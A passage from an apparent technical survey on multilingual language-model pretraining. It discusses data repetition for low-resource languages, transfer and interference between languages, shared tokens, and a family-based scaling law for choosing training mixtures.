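| 1 billion | 31 | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 billion | 15 | 47 | 25 | 8 |

The counts mostly fall as the corpus or the model grows. They are noisy, perhaps because the loss changes little around its minimum. They are compatible with the four-epoch rule, under which repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for up to four epochs. The table gives the number of passes after which further repetition does harm, and a pass just before that point adds almost nothing.

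Jeha and colleagues then fixed the Arabic at 200 million tokens and added English, which did not help the smallest model. The largest model, with 1.43 billion parameters, reached a loss of 3.089 after 7 epochs when trained on Arabic alone. With English added and an Arabic share of 21%, it reached 2.692 after 77 epochs of the Arabic text. A search for better training settings, such as the learning rate, lowered the Arabic-only loss only as far as 2.995. After the same search, the mixed model did best at a 10% Arabic share and 50 epochs, with a loss of 2.678. These epoch counts are well above the 15 to 20 that Sedova and colleagues found, but the run was also longer, at 97 billion tokens, and the loss barely changed between Arabic shares of 10% and 20%.

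To express the gain as an amount of text, Jeha and colleagues trained Arabic-only models on corpora of different sizes and worked out how much text such a model would need to match the mixed model. They did this for the loss and for accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions that they machine-translated from English. The table gives the results as multiples of the 200 million tokens.

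| Measure | 380 million parameters | 600 million | 1.43 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Arabic loss | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| ARC Easy, same training settings | 2.0 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| ARC Easy, settings tuned for the mixed model only | 2.1 | 6.4 | 13.4 |

The loss figures are more reliable than the accuracy figures for estimating how much Arabic the English replaces. The accuracy curve is so shallow that, in the largest model, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the multiple by about 45%. The multiple of 13.4 also compares a tuned model with untuned ones, and it corresponds to 2.7 billion tokens, more than the largest corpus Jeha and colleagues tried. Still, the tuned mixed model scored 41.4%, about the same as an Arabic-only model trained on ten times as much Arabic. Jeha and colleagues suggest that English supplies facts that a small Arabic corpus lacks. This is plausible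 for science questions written in English, but less so for questions about, say, Moroccan law.

Mixing English with Arabic saves Arabic text but not computing power. The best Arabic-only run with the standard settings needed 1.4 billion training tokens, while 97 billion were budgeted for the mixed run. The extra computing hardly matters to a developer who was going to train on English anyway.

### Translated and machine-written text

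Machine translation enlarges a scarce corpus, which mixing in English does not. If the corpus becomes ten times as large, a model can train on the same amount of text in one epoch instead of ten. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) covers 36 languages and, for the smallest of them, reports more than ten times as much text as HPLT 3.0 has. But the translations keep the names, places and idioms of the English originals. Models trained on native text did better in tests of Norwegian idiom and local knowledge, though models trained on translations sometimes did better on Norwegian versions of English benchmarks.

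Models can also train on the two kinds of text in sequence. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) describes models that trained on machine-translated Indonesian or Tamil and then briefly on native text (1 billion tokens for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil). They predicted native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. The Tamil models even outperformed models trained only on 5 billion native tokens, so the translations helped at least as much as another 2.5 billion tokens of native Tamil would have. However, Indonesian models trained only on native text scored 3 to 11 points higher at detecting toxic language, which depends more on local usage.

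Language models can also write new text directly. *BhashaKritika* (2025) presents 540 billion tokens that multilingual models generated in ten Indian languages, and reports that a model with 1 billion parameters trained on such text performed nearly as well as one trained on real text. Both methods need a system that already handles the language well, so they probably help more with Hindi or Tamil than with a language like Nuer.

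### Parallel text

Parallel text gives the same content in two languages. There is too little of it to change the number of epochs much, but it has a different effect from ordinary text. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.35 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of French, German or Spanish, with and without the documents that contain both languages. These bilingual documents made up about 2% of the corpus. Only 14% of them were parallel, and most of the rest switched between languages without translating anything.

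Without the mixed documents, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Putting back only the parallel documents, roughly 0.3% of the corpus, raised it to 20.2. Putting back the much larger set of language-switching documents raised it only to 12.4. Part of the drop occurred because the model trained without mixed documents often failed to switch languages. When asked for German, it produced German less than half the time.

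Other abilities hardly depended on these documents. The score on one test of answering questions across languages fell from 30.4 to 27.5, the score on another rose slightly, and results on reasoning benchmarks mostly changed little. Translated pages are therefore probably not the main reason that English text in a mixture helps a scarce language, though Shao and colleagues tested only large European languages in Latin script. A developer who wants the model to translate has good reason to keep the parallel documents, which a filter for single-language text would remove.

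### Cleaner text or fewer epochs

Any filter that removes text in the right language makes U smaller and raises the number of epochs at a given share. The saturation function gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose, again with an illustrative λ of 0.5, that a filter cuts a corpus from 10 billion tokens to 5 billion. In a run with 10 billion training tokens of the language, effective data falls from 10 billion to 8.9 billion, so the filter is worthwhile if the remaining text is at least 12% more useful per token. With 40 billion training tokens, effective data falls from 25.5 billion to 14.7 billion and the remaining text has to be at least 74% more useful, so filters should be looser for longer runs.

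Sedova and colleagues found this pattern in English web text ranked by a quality classifier. When they cut the ranked groups to the same size, the highest-ranked text always performed best. When the sizes differed, the model trained on the top 1%, which held only 26 million tokens, soon overfitted. Text from the 95th to the 99th percentile gave the lowest loss for about the first 5 billion training tokens, after which the broader band from the 90th to the 99th overtook it. With five times as much text in each band, the broader band took the lead at about 14 billion tokens, and with ten times as much, it did not do so within the 30 billion tokens of training.

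These tests used only one language and measured how well the model predicted the kind of text the classifier selects. Muennighoff and colleagues, also working in English, found that filtering helped mainly when the original data was noisy. In small-language corpora, much of the noise is text in the wrong language, which can be removed without losing any text in the intended language.

Cleaning MADLAD-400 cut the median language from 7.1 million tokens to 1.2 million. If a developer had planned to train on 24 million tokens of such a language, the number of epochs would rise from about 3.4 to 20. But if all the removed text was noise, the original plan included only about 3.4 passes over the good text, plus about 20 million tokens of noise, which may harm the model's performance in other languages as well. The developer can keep the 3.4 passes, which take about 4 million tokens, and give the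 other 20 million to another language.

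## Measuring how much one language helps another

Jeha and colleagues measured how much Arabic text the English in a mixture can replace, but only for that pair. A developer with dozens of languages needs a comparable figure for every pair, in both directions. The figure also has to separate transfer from displacement, since a higher Arabic loss may only mean that English took the place of some Arabic tokens.

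### The bilingual transfer score

In ATLAS, Longpre and colleagues remove the displacement by training the bilingual model for longer. Their bilingual transfer score for a source language s and a target language t compares two models with 2 billion parameters each.

1. Train one model on t alone for 42 billion tokens, about 10,000 training steps, and record its held-out loss in t.
2. Train the other on a mixture of half s and half t.
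3. Count the tokens, in both languages together, that the bilingual model needs to reach the recorded loss.
4. Compare that count with 84 billion, twice the original number, at which point the bilingual model has also trained on 42 billion tokens of t.

Write d_mono for the 42 billion tokens and d_bi for the bilingual model's count. Then

score = (2 · d_mono − d_bi) / d_mono

| Tokens the bilingual model needs | Of these, in the target language | Score | Target tokens that one source token replaces |
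|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 21 billion | +1 | 1 |
| 63 billion | 31.5 billion | +0.5 | 0.33 |
| 84 billion | 42 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 105 billion | 52.5 billion | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 126 billion | 63 billion | −1 | −0.33 |

In the second row, training on 31.5 billion tokens of each language has the same effect as training on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. The source tokens therefore replace 10.5 billion target tokens, so each source token replaces a third of a target token. At a score of zero, the source tokens make no difference, and below zero the model needs extra target text to make up for them.

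A bilingual run can have a positive score and still need more training than a run on the target language alone. Unless the score is above 1, a developer who cares only about the target language and has plenty of text in it should train on that language alone. Smaller positive scores matter when the target text runs out, or when the developer wants the source language in the model anyway.

Counting in tokens makes small differences in loss look large. A score of −0.4 means the model needed 20% more target text. In the Chinchilla law with β = 0.3, that much extra text reduces the data term, which is only part of the loss, by about 5%. The score is also undefined if the bilingual model never reaches the recorded loss. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) therefore compares the two losses directly after equal numbers of target tokens.

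Any score for how much one language helps another is the net of gains and losses. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes a grammar test that separately counts the sentences only the bilingual model judged correctly and those only the monolingual model did. If the two counts are equal, the models have the same accuracy, even if the added language changed many answers.

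### From 80 measured pairs to a full matrix

Longpre and colleagues directly measured only 80 of the language pairs in their 38-language matrix, which has 1,444 cells. (Their appendix gives 90, the number of ordered pairs among ten languages.) All of the measured pairs come from ten languages with at least a fair amount of text, including English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi.

They estimated the other scores from an experiment that took 38 training runs, rather than the 703 needed to train a bilingual model for every pair. They continued training their 420-language UniMax model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss changed in the others. They then fitted a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the measured scores from four features: the source language's gain from training on its own text, the target language's gain from training on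 its own, the difference between the two, and the change in the target's loss after training on the source. On held-out measured pairs, the forest explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85).

That figure applies to pairs among the ten measured languages. The other 28 have no measured scores, so the accuracy of their estimates is unknown. Repeating a small language's text may also damage the model, making transfer from that language look worse than it is. The continued training lasted at least 30,000 steps, or about 126 billion tokens at the batch size of the 2-billion-parameter models. For Swahili, with 770 million tokens, that is about 160 epochs.

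### Which languages help which

Longpre and colleagues show 30 of the languages in their main results. English is among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 targets, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Close relatives of a target are also good sources. Longpre and colleagues name Swedish and German as the main sources of help for Norwegian, and Indonesian for Malay.

Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, reanalysed the scores of 24 of the languages. English had the highest average score as a source, at −0.005, followed by Hebrew at −0.074. On average, therefore, even English replaced almost no target text, although it helped some targets and hurt others.

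Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. These scores mean that the model needed about 12% more target text when the scripts matched and 20% more when they differed. Sharing a language family also raised the score, but by less. Both differences were statistically significant, but they are weak predictors of any particular pair's score. When Harmsen and colleagues predicted scores from script alone, their predictions correlated at only 0.14 with the scores in the matrix.

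Predictions based on several hundred features of grammar and sound had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured benefit for languages not used to fit the model. A model that used only script, family, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia reached 0.62, but with only 24 languages, the difference could be due to chance. When both languages in a pair were new, the correlation for the model using grammar and sound fell to 0.41. Such predictions can suggest which pairs to test first, but the pairs still need to be tested.

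Transfer between two languages often differs by direction. Across all pairs, the score from language A to language B had almost no correlation with the score from B to A (r = −0.11). Pairs that share both family and script, such as French and Spanish or Russian and Ukrainian, were far more symmetric than pairs such as Chinese and Persian. Transfer from English tends to be better than transfer to it. In the experiments of von Rad and colleagues, adding English to German, French, Arabic or Chinese raised the loss in those languages by 0.6% on average, while adding them to English raised the English loss by 2.6%. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) reports a much stronger inverse relation (r = −0.93) between how much a language helps others and how much they help it, but for examples placed in a prompt rather than training data.

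Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with all the other languages. Noisy or heavily repeated text could be responsible, since all the scores for these two languages are estimates. Script cannot be the whole reason, because the matrix also includes Arabic and Persian, and all four languages use forms of the Arabic script.

The scores also depend on model size and training length. In larger models, negative scores were closer to zero and positive ones were slightly higher. Scores fell with longer training, but the gap between good and bad pairs appeared early and stayed about the same. A matrix measured at 2 billion parameters is therefore more useful for ranking source languages than for predicting how much text one would save in a larger model.

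### The interference matrix

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained a model for every pair among 83 languages, so they did not have to estimate any scores. They could afford this because the models were tiny: encoders with two layers, trained for 10,000 steps on 1 million sentences per language. If L_A is the loss in language A of a model trained on A alone, and L_AB is the loss in A of a model trained on A and B, the score is

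I_AB = (L_A − L_AB) / L_A

A score of −0.05 means that adding B raised the loss in A by 5%. Every score was negative except the one for Croatian's effect on Bosnian, which was slightly positive.

These results look worse than those of ATLAS, partly because the test is harder. If a bilingual model divides the same 10,000 steps between two languages, it trains on each for half as long, and the score counts the lost training as interference. The models also have only two layers, which leaves little capacity for a second language. Alastruey and colleagues chose such shallow models partly to make the effects of mixing easier to see.

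Languages of the same family did not interfere less with each other than with outsiders. The loss depended more on the target language's family. Germanic and Semitic languages lost little with any partner, while Celtic and Turkic languages lost a lot. Languages with the same script did interfere less with each other. The matrix was again asymmetric. Welsh, for example, interfered little with its partners but lost a lot when paired with them.

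Low-resource languages interfered more with other languages and were more affected by interference themselves, even though every language had the same number of sentences. Alastruey and colleagues attribute this to lower text quality, which would also fit the poor scores of Urdu and Pashto in ATLAS.

The matrix was then checked against 24-layer models. On a test of recognising what a user wants, a model trained only on Greek scored 45.8%. Adding one language reduced the score to 42.7% on average if its predicted interference was low, and to 40.2% if it was high. With four added languages, the score was 36.4% for the low-interference group and 36.2% for the high-interference group. The matrix was therefore useful for choosing one language to add to Greek but made little difference when choosing four.

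### English or Russian as the dominant language

Models often combine many small languages with one dominant language. Foroutan and colleagues tested this case by training a model of 1.1 billion parameters on two overlapping groups of languages. One group was mostly Slavic, including Ukrainian, Bulgarian and Czech, and the other used Cyrillic script, including Ukrainian, Kazakh and Tajik. The dominant language, which they call the pivot, was English, Russian, or equal amounts of both, and they varied its share of the training tokens.

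Up to a share of 50%, English and Russian gave about the same average loss in the other languages, although Russian should have been the better pivot in both groups because it belongs to the same family as most of the first and has the same script as all of the second. From 60%, Russian gave a slightly lower loss. Equal amounts of English and Russian gave the lowest loss in both groups.

Foroutan and colleagues suggest that the variety of English text helps the smaller languages as much as the similarity of Russian does, as long as those languages have enough text of their own. When they have little, similarity matters more. The tie may also arise because Ukrainian, Bulgarian and the others already help one another, so the mixture includes some of what Russian offers, while English adds something different. That would also explain why combining English and Russian worked best. Scores for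 single pairs of languages cannot capture such overlaps, which later scaling laws account for by comparing combinations of languages.

### Where the results conflict

The results of the pivot experiment are consistent with the ATLAS matrix. In ATLAS, English is among the best sources for many languages outside its own family, so it is expected to do well as a pivot for Slavic languages. Russian's advantage when the pivot makes up a large share of the training data fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that similarity between languages helps.

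The amount of target text explains another apparent contradiction. Jeha and colleagues found that English greatly lowered the Arabic loss, while von Rad and colleagues found that English raised it. Jeha and colleagues used only 200 million distinct tokens of Arabic, whereas von Rad and colleagues measured the loss after about 11 billion training tokens of Arabic. Von Rad and colleagues also saw transfer into the other languages decline during training until it levelled off at 8 to 10 billion tokens. A source language can thus help a target that has little text but harm the same target when it has plenty, so a score measured with 42 billion target tokens probably understates how much a source would help a language with little text.

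The disagreement about language families is harder to resolve, and part of it may come from how the teams define a family. Longpre and colleagues list English, French, Russian and Hindi all as Indo-European. Alastruey and colleagues put them in four separate families: Germanic, Italic, Balto-Slavic and Indo-Aryan. In the second study, the 12 Indo-Aryan languages use seven scripts, and each of the four South Dravidian languages has its own. An average within either family consists mostly or entirely of pairs with different scripts, which could hide a benefit from belonging to the same family. Both teams agree that sharing a script helps, and this finding is better supported than any about language families.

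The tokenizer could have produced the script effect on its own. The ATLAS tokenizer divides 64,000 vocabulary entries among more than 400 languages, so an Arabic or Chinese token may hold very little text. To test this, von Rad and colleagues trained 39 models of 1 billion parameters with a copy of that tokenizer and with others built for 20, five or two languages. The order of the results was the same with every tokenizer. Adding English helped French most, left German about the same and raised the loss in Arabic and Chinese. The tokenizer is therefore unlikely to be the cause. But French and German share a script and the Indo-European family with English, while Arabic and Chinese share neither, so these four pairs cannot separate the effect of script from that of family.

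### Shared subwords

Longpre and colleagues suggest that a common script helps mainly because it lets two languages share tokens. If English and Spanish both use the token "actor", the model can use what it learns about that token from English text when it predicts Spanish.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, tested this by changing which tokens two languages share. They trained small models on English and one other language, without changing how the tokenizer splits words. In some models, they gave the second language its own copies of tokens it would normally share with English, so the Spanish "actor" had a separate vocabulary entry from the English "actor". They then trained each model on English examples of the XNLI task and tested it in the other language, where guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

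| Test language | All overlapping tokens shared | Only those with similar meanings | Only those with different meanings | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

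Without shared tokens, accuracy fell almost to chance in most languages, while English scores barely changed. For Arabic and Chinese, shared tokens with similar meanings made up only 10% to 20% of the text but helped more than those with different meanings. Many of the similar-meaning tokens were English words in Arabic or Chinese sentences, so even languages with different scripts share some vocabulary.

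*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) reports that words that look the same in Dutch and English became easier for Dutch–English models to predict when the two languages shared their tokens, even if the meanings differed. The effect disappeared when the languages shared almost no tokens.

This is good evidence that shared tokens can help a model transfer a skill from one language to another. It is weaker evidence about how much English text helps a model predict Arabic, because Kallini and colleagues tested tasks learned from English examples rather than held-out loss. They also used small models, with 85 million parameters apart from the vocabulary, and cite earlier experiments with bilingual encoders in which token overlap made little difference.

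### Shared internal representations

One language may also help another through the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces from a sentence. If a sentence and its translation have similar representations, later layers can process them similarly, and what the model learns in one language should apply in the other.

Von Rad and colleagues measured how often a sentence's representation was closer to its translation's than to any other sentence's. Tokenizers built for fewer languages raised this rate in the first half of the network. For English and German, the rate first reached 90% in layer 11 with the five-language tokenizer and in layer 13 with the 419-language one. With tokenizers built for fewer languages, the neurons involved in recalling a fact in one language also overlapped more with those involved in recalling it in the other. Transfer barely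 changed, however, and each tokenizer's average stayed within half a percentage point of the overall average.

Closer representations in the early layers are therefore not enough to produce more transfer. The later layers matched translations well with both tokenizers, so the experiment doesn't show whether transfer depends on them. In Alastruey and colleagues' own data, the similarity between languages' representations did not predict which languages interfered with each other. They measured this similarity on translated sentences, using two existing multilingual encoders.

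### The content of English text

Longpre and colleagues and Foroutan and colleagues both suggest that English helps so many languages because English web text is varied and of high quality. A model could learn facts or patterns of argument from it that are useful in any language. The equal results for English and Russian at moderate shares fit this explanation. So does Jeha and colleagues' finding that English improved answers to science questions more than it improved Arabic loss.

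The remaining evidence is indirect. When Harmsen and colleagues adjusted the ATLAS scores for script, the distances between languages and the size of each language's Wikipedia, English lost first place to languages such as Marathi and Filipino. The new leader changed between reruns, so only English's fall from first place is reliable. This fall suggests that English owes its original rank more to its resources or script than to its grammar, but Wikipedia size is a crude measure of what the training text contains. Text quality is also not enough by itself, since von Rad and colleagues used filtered, high-quality English and still saw a higher loss in Arabic and Chinese.

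Foroutan and colleagues also trained 3-billion-parameter models on 1,834 languages, none of them English. The loss on English fell as the 25 languages with the most text got a larger share. They again credit related languages such as German and French. But the English results correlated at least as strongly with the share of Slavic languages (0.85) as with the share of Germanic ones (0.81). The shares of the large languages rose and fell together, so the correlations cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of better or more varied text. A cleaner test would compare pivots with the same content, such as English pages and their Russian translations.

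## A scaling law that treats language families as independent

Transfer scores for pairs of languages can help a developer choose which languages to combine, but they do not predict the losses of a whole mixture. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2025) makes that prediction manageable for 23 languages by sorting them into five families and assuming that each family's loss depends only on its own share of the training data. Under that assumption, the best mixture can be calculated with a few lines of algebra. The assumption held for the combinations of families tested in the paper, but a later experiment with Chinese, Japanese and Spanish contradicts it.

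### A forerunner in machine translation

A law for translation models had already linked loss to the training mixture. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained more than 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Most learned two translation directions, such as English to German and English to Chinese, with at least 600 million sentences for each, so text never ran short. When p is the share of direction i, its loss followed

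L_i = β_(p,i) · N^(−α_i) + L∞_i

Only the multiplier β changed with the share. The exponent α and the irreducible loss L∞ stayed the same within the uncertainty of the fit, so enlarging a model by a given factor reduced the loss above L∞ by the same fraction in every mixture.

The trouble is that β needs a separate estimate for each share. The formula therefore describes mixtures that someone has already trained and cannot predict the loss of a new one. Fernandes and colleagues got around this with an effective number of parameters, the size of a model trained on direction i alone that would reach the same loss. As a fraction of N, this number depended on the share but not on the size of the model, and a smooth curve described it well:

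f_i(p) = p + c₁ · p^c₂ · (1 − p)^c₃

Putting f_i(p) · N into the law for a single direction gave almost perfect predictions for English to German and English to Chinese. For translation out of English, f was roughly equal to p, so a model trained half on German did about as well as a German-only model of half the size. Languages with small shares did better than this, and at a 5% share the effective size was more than 15% of the model's size. Pairing German with French instead of Chinese made no significant difference.

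He and colleagues criticise this law for needing a new β at every share, which is true of the first formula but not of the second. A harder problem arises with more than two languages. With two directions, p also fixes the share of the other one, but with 23 languages the remaining 1 − p can be divided among the other 22 in countless ways, and f has no term for that division. The law also omits the number of training tokens.

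### The independence hypothesis

He and colleagues trained more than 100 ordinary language models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on the following groups.

| Family | Languages | Available tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Germanic | English, German, Dutch, Danish | 1,463 billion |
| Romance | Spanish, French, Italian, Romanian, Catalan | 137 billion |
| Slavic | Russian, Ukrainian, Slovak, Serbian, Croatian | 127 billion |
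| Indic | Hindi, Bengali, Nepali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam | 41 billion |
| Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | 67 billion |

"Family" is a loose word here. Germanic, Romance and Slavic are branches of Indo-European. The first four Indic languages are also Indo-European, but the last four are Dravidian and unrelated to them. Within each family, He and colleagues set the proportions by temperature sampling with an exponent of 0.5. They capped English at half of the Germanic text because English would otherwise have made up most of it.

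They hypothesize that a family's loss depends on its own share and not on how the other families divide the rest. To test this, they trained models on Romance, Germanic and Slavic text, held Romance at 20% or 50%, and varied the other two. The Romance loss did not noticeably change. Three other combinations of families, one of them with Chinese, gave the same result. As a control, they split the Indic languages between two groups. With the first group's share fixed, its loss fell as the second group's share rose, which shows that the method can detect transfer.

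The flat Romance loss shows that Germanic and Slavic text are interchangeable for Romance, but not that they have no effect. If a Germanic token and a Slavic token helped Romance equally, replacing one with the other would leave the loss unchanged. The law only requires the two to be interchangeable, because its fitted constants can account for any help that comes equally from the rest of the mixture.

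### The form of the law

For a given model size and number of tokens, the law is a power of the family's share:

L_i = L*_i · p_i^(−γ_i)

L*_i is the loss when family i makes up all the training text. The exponent γ_i determines how quickly the loss rises as the share shrinks. Halving the share multiplies the loss by 2^γ_i, an increase of 4.8% for Germanic (γ = 0.068) and 9.5% for Indic (γ = 0.131).

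He and colleagues fitted these constants to models with 397 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, using five shares between 25% and 100% for each family. Under the independence hypothesis, a run with 37.5% Romance and 62.5% Germanic text provides a data point for both families, so they needed 15 runs instead of 25. For Germanic and Slavic, the curves explained 99% of the variation in loss.

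When they changed the model size or the number of tokens, the plots of log loss against log share moved up or down but stayed parallel. They concluded that γ depends on neither N nor D, and replaced L*_i with the Chinchilla law:

L_i = (E_i + A_i/N^α_i + B_i/D^β_i) · p_i^(−γ_i)

D is the total for all families, and the last factor accounts for the share.

Some of the fitted constants are hard to believe. He and colleagues estimate E at 1.303 for Romance and 1.696 for Germanic but at 0.001 for Slavic and Indic, which would mean a large enough model could predict Slavic text almost without error. Their models probably cover too narrow a range of sizes to separate E from the other terms.

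The law also multiplies E by the share factor, whereas Fernandes and colleagues found that the irreducible loss did not depend on the share. With a 20% share of Chinese, the factor is 5^0.109, or about 1.19, so the Chinese loss would stay 19% above E even with unlimited parameters and tokens. That can't be right, because 20% of unlimited tokens is still unlimited. The difference is hard to see in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, but it would matter for predictions about much larger ones. Under He and colleagues' law, a smaller share raises the loss by the same percentage at every model size, whereas if the share affects only the reducible part of the loss, the choice of mixture matters less as models grow.

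### Deriving the best mixture

The best mixture minimises the weighted total

w_1 · L*_1 · p_1^(−γ_1) + … + w_5 · L*_5 · p_5^(−γ_5),

with shares that add up to 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the constraint by adding the term λ · (p_1 + … + p_5 − 1) to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each share to zero gives, for every family,

w_i · L*_i · γ_i · p_i^(−(1 + γ_i)) = λ

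The left side is the rate at which the weighted loss falls as the family's share grows. At the optimum this rate is the same everywhere. If it were higher for Indic than for Germanic, moving tokens from Germanic to Indic would lower the total. The total curves upwards in every share, so the solution is a minimum and not a maximum. Solving for the share gives

p_i = (w_i · L*_i · γ_i / λ)^(1/(1 + γ_i)),

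where λ takes whatever value makes the shares add up to 1. Since every γ is below 0.15, the outer exponent is close to 1, and therefore

p_i ≈ w_i · L*_i · γ_i / (w_1 · L*_1 · γ_1 + … + w_5 · L*_5 · γ_5)

This formula gives a language family a larger share if the family has a higher importance weight, a higher loss when trained alone, or a loss that is more sensitive to its share. It does not use corpus size, the only input to most sampling rules.

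Dividing each family's loss by L*_i to normalise it simplifies the formula further. This amounts to setting w_i = 1/L*_i, so L*_i cancels and each share is γ_i divided by the sum of the five exponents, 0.482. For Romance, that is 0.080/0.482, or 16.6%. The table compares these approximate shares with an exact solution for the same exponents and with the numerical solution that He and colleagues used for their 85-million-parameter model.

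| Family | γ | Approximate share | Exact share for the same γ | He and colleagues' numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.080 | 16.6% | 16.4% | 16.6% |
| Slavic | 0.094 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Indic | 0.131 | 27.2% | 27.5% | 29.8% |
| Germanic | 0.068 | 14.1% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Sino-Tibetan | 0.109 | 22.6% | 22.7% | 22.0% |

The approximation is off by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to explain the 2.6-point gap for Indic. That gap probably arises because the exponents in the table come from the models with 397 million parameters, and a fit to the smaller models would give slightly different ones.

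### Tests at 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters

He and colleagues then trained models on the calculated mixtures and on three simpler ones, with 50 billion tokens each. The table gives the sum of the five families' losses. The natural distribution here is the one left after English was capped.

| Mixture | Raw, 85 million | Raw, 1.2 billion | Normalised, 85 million | Normalised, 1.2 billion |
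|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10.974 | 9.236 | 5.912 | 5.946 |
| Natural distribution | 11.025 | 9.108 | 6.017 | 5.982 |
| Temperature sampling, a = 0.5 | 11.012 | 9.190 | 5.950 | 5.970 |
| Family law | 10.969 | 9.104 | 5.895 | 5.904 |

The law's mixture had the lowest total loss in all four comparisons, but by tiny margins. For raw losses at 85 million parameters, its total was 0.005 lower than that of equal shares, or about 0.001 per family. For normalised losses, the gain was 0.017, or 0.3%.

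The law predicts gains this small. With the published exponents, its normalised totals are 5.843 for equal shares and 5.826 for the calculated mixture, and the difference of 0.017 agrees with the measured difference. Both totals are about 0.07 too low, so the law was better at comparing the two mixtures than at predicting their losses. The total changes slowly near its minimum, and equal shares among five families with plenty of text were already close to the best mixture.

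At 1.2 billion parameters, the law's mixture had a raw total loss 0.132 lower than equal shares did, but this gap may be misleading because the equal-shares run had suspiciously high losses. Its Romance loss was 2.349 with a 20.0% share, while another run with 20.7% Romance reached 2.313, a drop more than five times as large as the law predicts. Its Slavic loss was 1.437, while a run with less Slavic text (18.0%) reached 1.424. Either chance or the rest of the mixture changed these losses more than the families' own shares did. The natural distribution, which was the worst mixture for the small models, came within 0.004 of the law's mixture for the large ones.

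The 1.2-billion-parameter run in the table used raw-loss shares calculated from the small models. Shares calculated for the larger size gave a total of 9.101 instead of 9.104, even though they cut Romance from 24.6% to 20.7%. The small difference is encouraging for developers who can run only small experiments. One would also expect it if many quite different mixtures were about equally good.

The mixture affects the losses of individual families much more than the total loss. In the small models, raising Indic's share from 7.9% under the natural distribution to 29.8% lowered its normalised loss by 14%. Germanic's share fell from 28.1% to 12.7%, and its loss rose by 5%.

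### The experiment with Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

Neither Japanese nor Korean is among the 23 languages, so He and colleagues never mixed Chinese with a language that has borrowed heavily from it. Cao and colleagues did, training models of 50 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They kept Chinese at 5% and began with 55% Japanese and 40% Spanish, then replaced Spanish with Japanese until Spanish was down to 5%. The three languages belong to different families, so under the family law the Chinese loss should have stayed the same throughout.

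The loss did not stay constant, and the law explained none of the variation (R² of zero or less). That R² is weak evidence by itself, because a formula that predicts a constant loss explains none of the variation, however small the variation is. A second experiment gave stronger evidence by comparing two models with 684 million parameters, both trained on 50% Chinese. One also trained on 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and the other on the reverse. The model with more Japanese had a substantially lower Chinese loss, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the many words that Chinese and Japanese share in writing.

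Japanese and Spanish are therefore not interchangeable for Chinese the way Germanic and Slavic were for Romance. Together, the two results suggest that the hypothesis is a reasonable approximation for some sets of languages and a poor one for others.

Cao and colleagues also used the family law to choose a mixture for ten languages from eight families and trained a model with 243 million parameters on it. The mixture did worse than equal shares on the sum of the ten losses, both raw (24.749 against 24.440) and normalised (12.153 against 11.985). This was a harsh test, since six of the eight families had only one language, and He and colleagues grouped languages into families partly because several languages together provide plenty of text. Still, the raw total was worse by 0.309, which is far larger than the gain of 0.005 that He and colleagues measured in their small models.

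A different grouping might help. He and colleagues mention grouping by shared vocabulary instead, which would put Chinese and Japanese together. Longpre and colleagues interpret their transfer scores as support for grouping by family, although a shared script mattered more than a shared family. But any grouping works only if, for the languages in a group, all the languages outside it are interchangeable. In ATLAS, English is among the best sources of transfer for so many languages that putting them all in its group would defeat the purpose of grouping.

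### Single languages, scarce data and repetition

The law recommends a share for the Romance family as a whole, but not for a language within it, such as Catalan. He and colleagues used an exponent of 0.5, which gives Catalan about 7% of the Romance tokens, and did not test whether another division would be better. The values of L* and γ also depend on that division. If a developer raised English from half of the Germanic text to 90%, the Germanic constants would have to be refitted. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem with a law that has a separate term for each language.

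Small shares are also a problem. The 397-million-parameter fit used shares of at least 25%, but most recommended shares are lower, and a developer with fifty language families would need much lower ones. As a share approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit. He and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong, because a model trained on Romance text alone would still predict some German. They also warn that the law may need an extra term for overfitting when there is little data.

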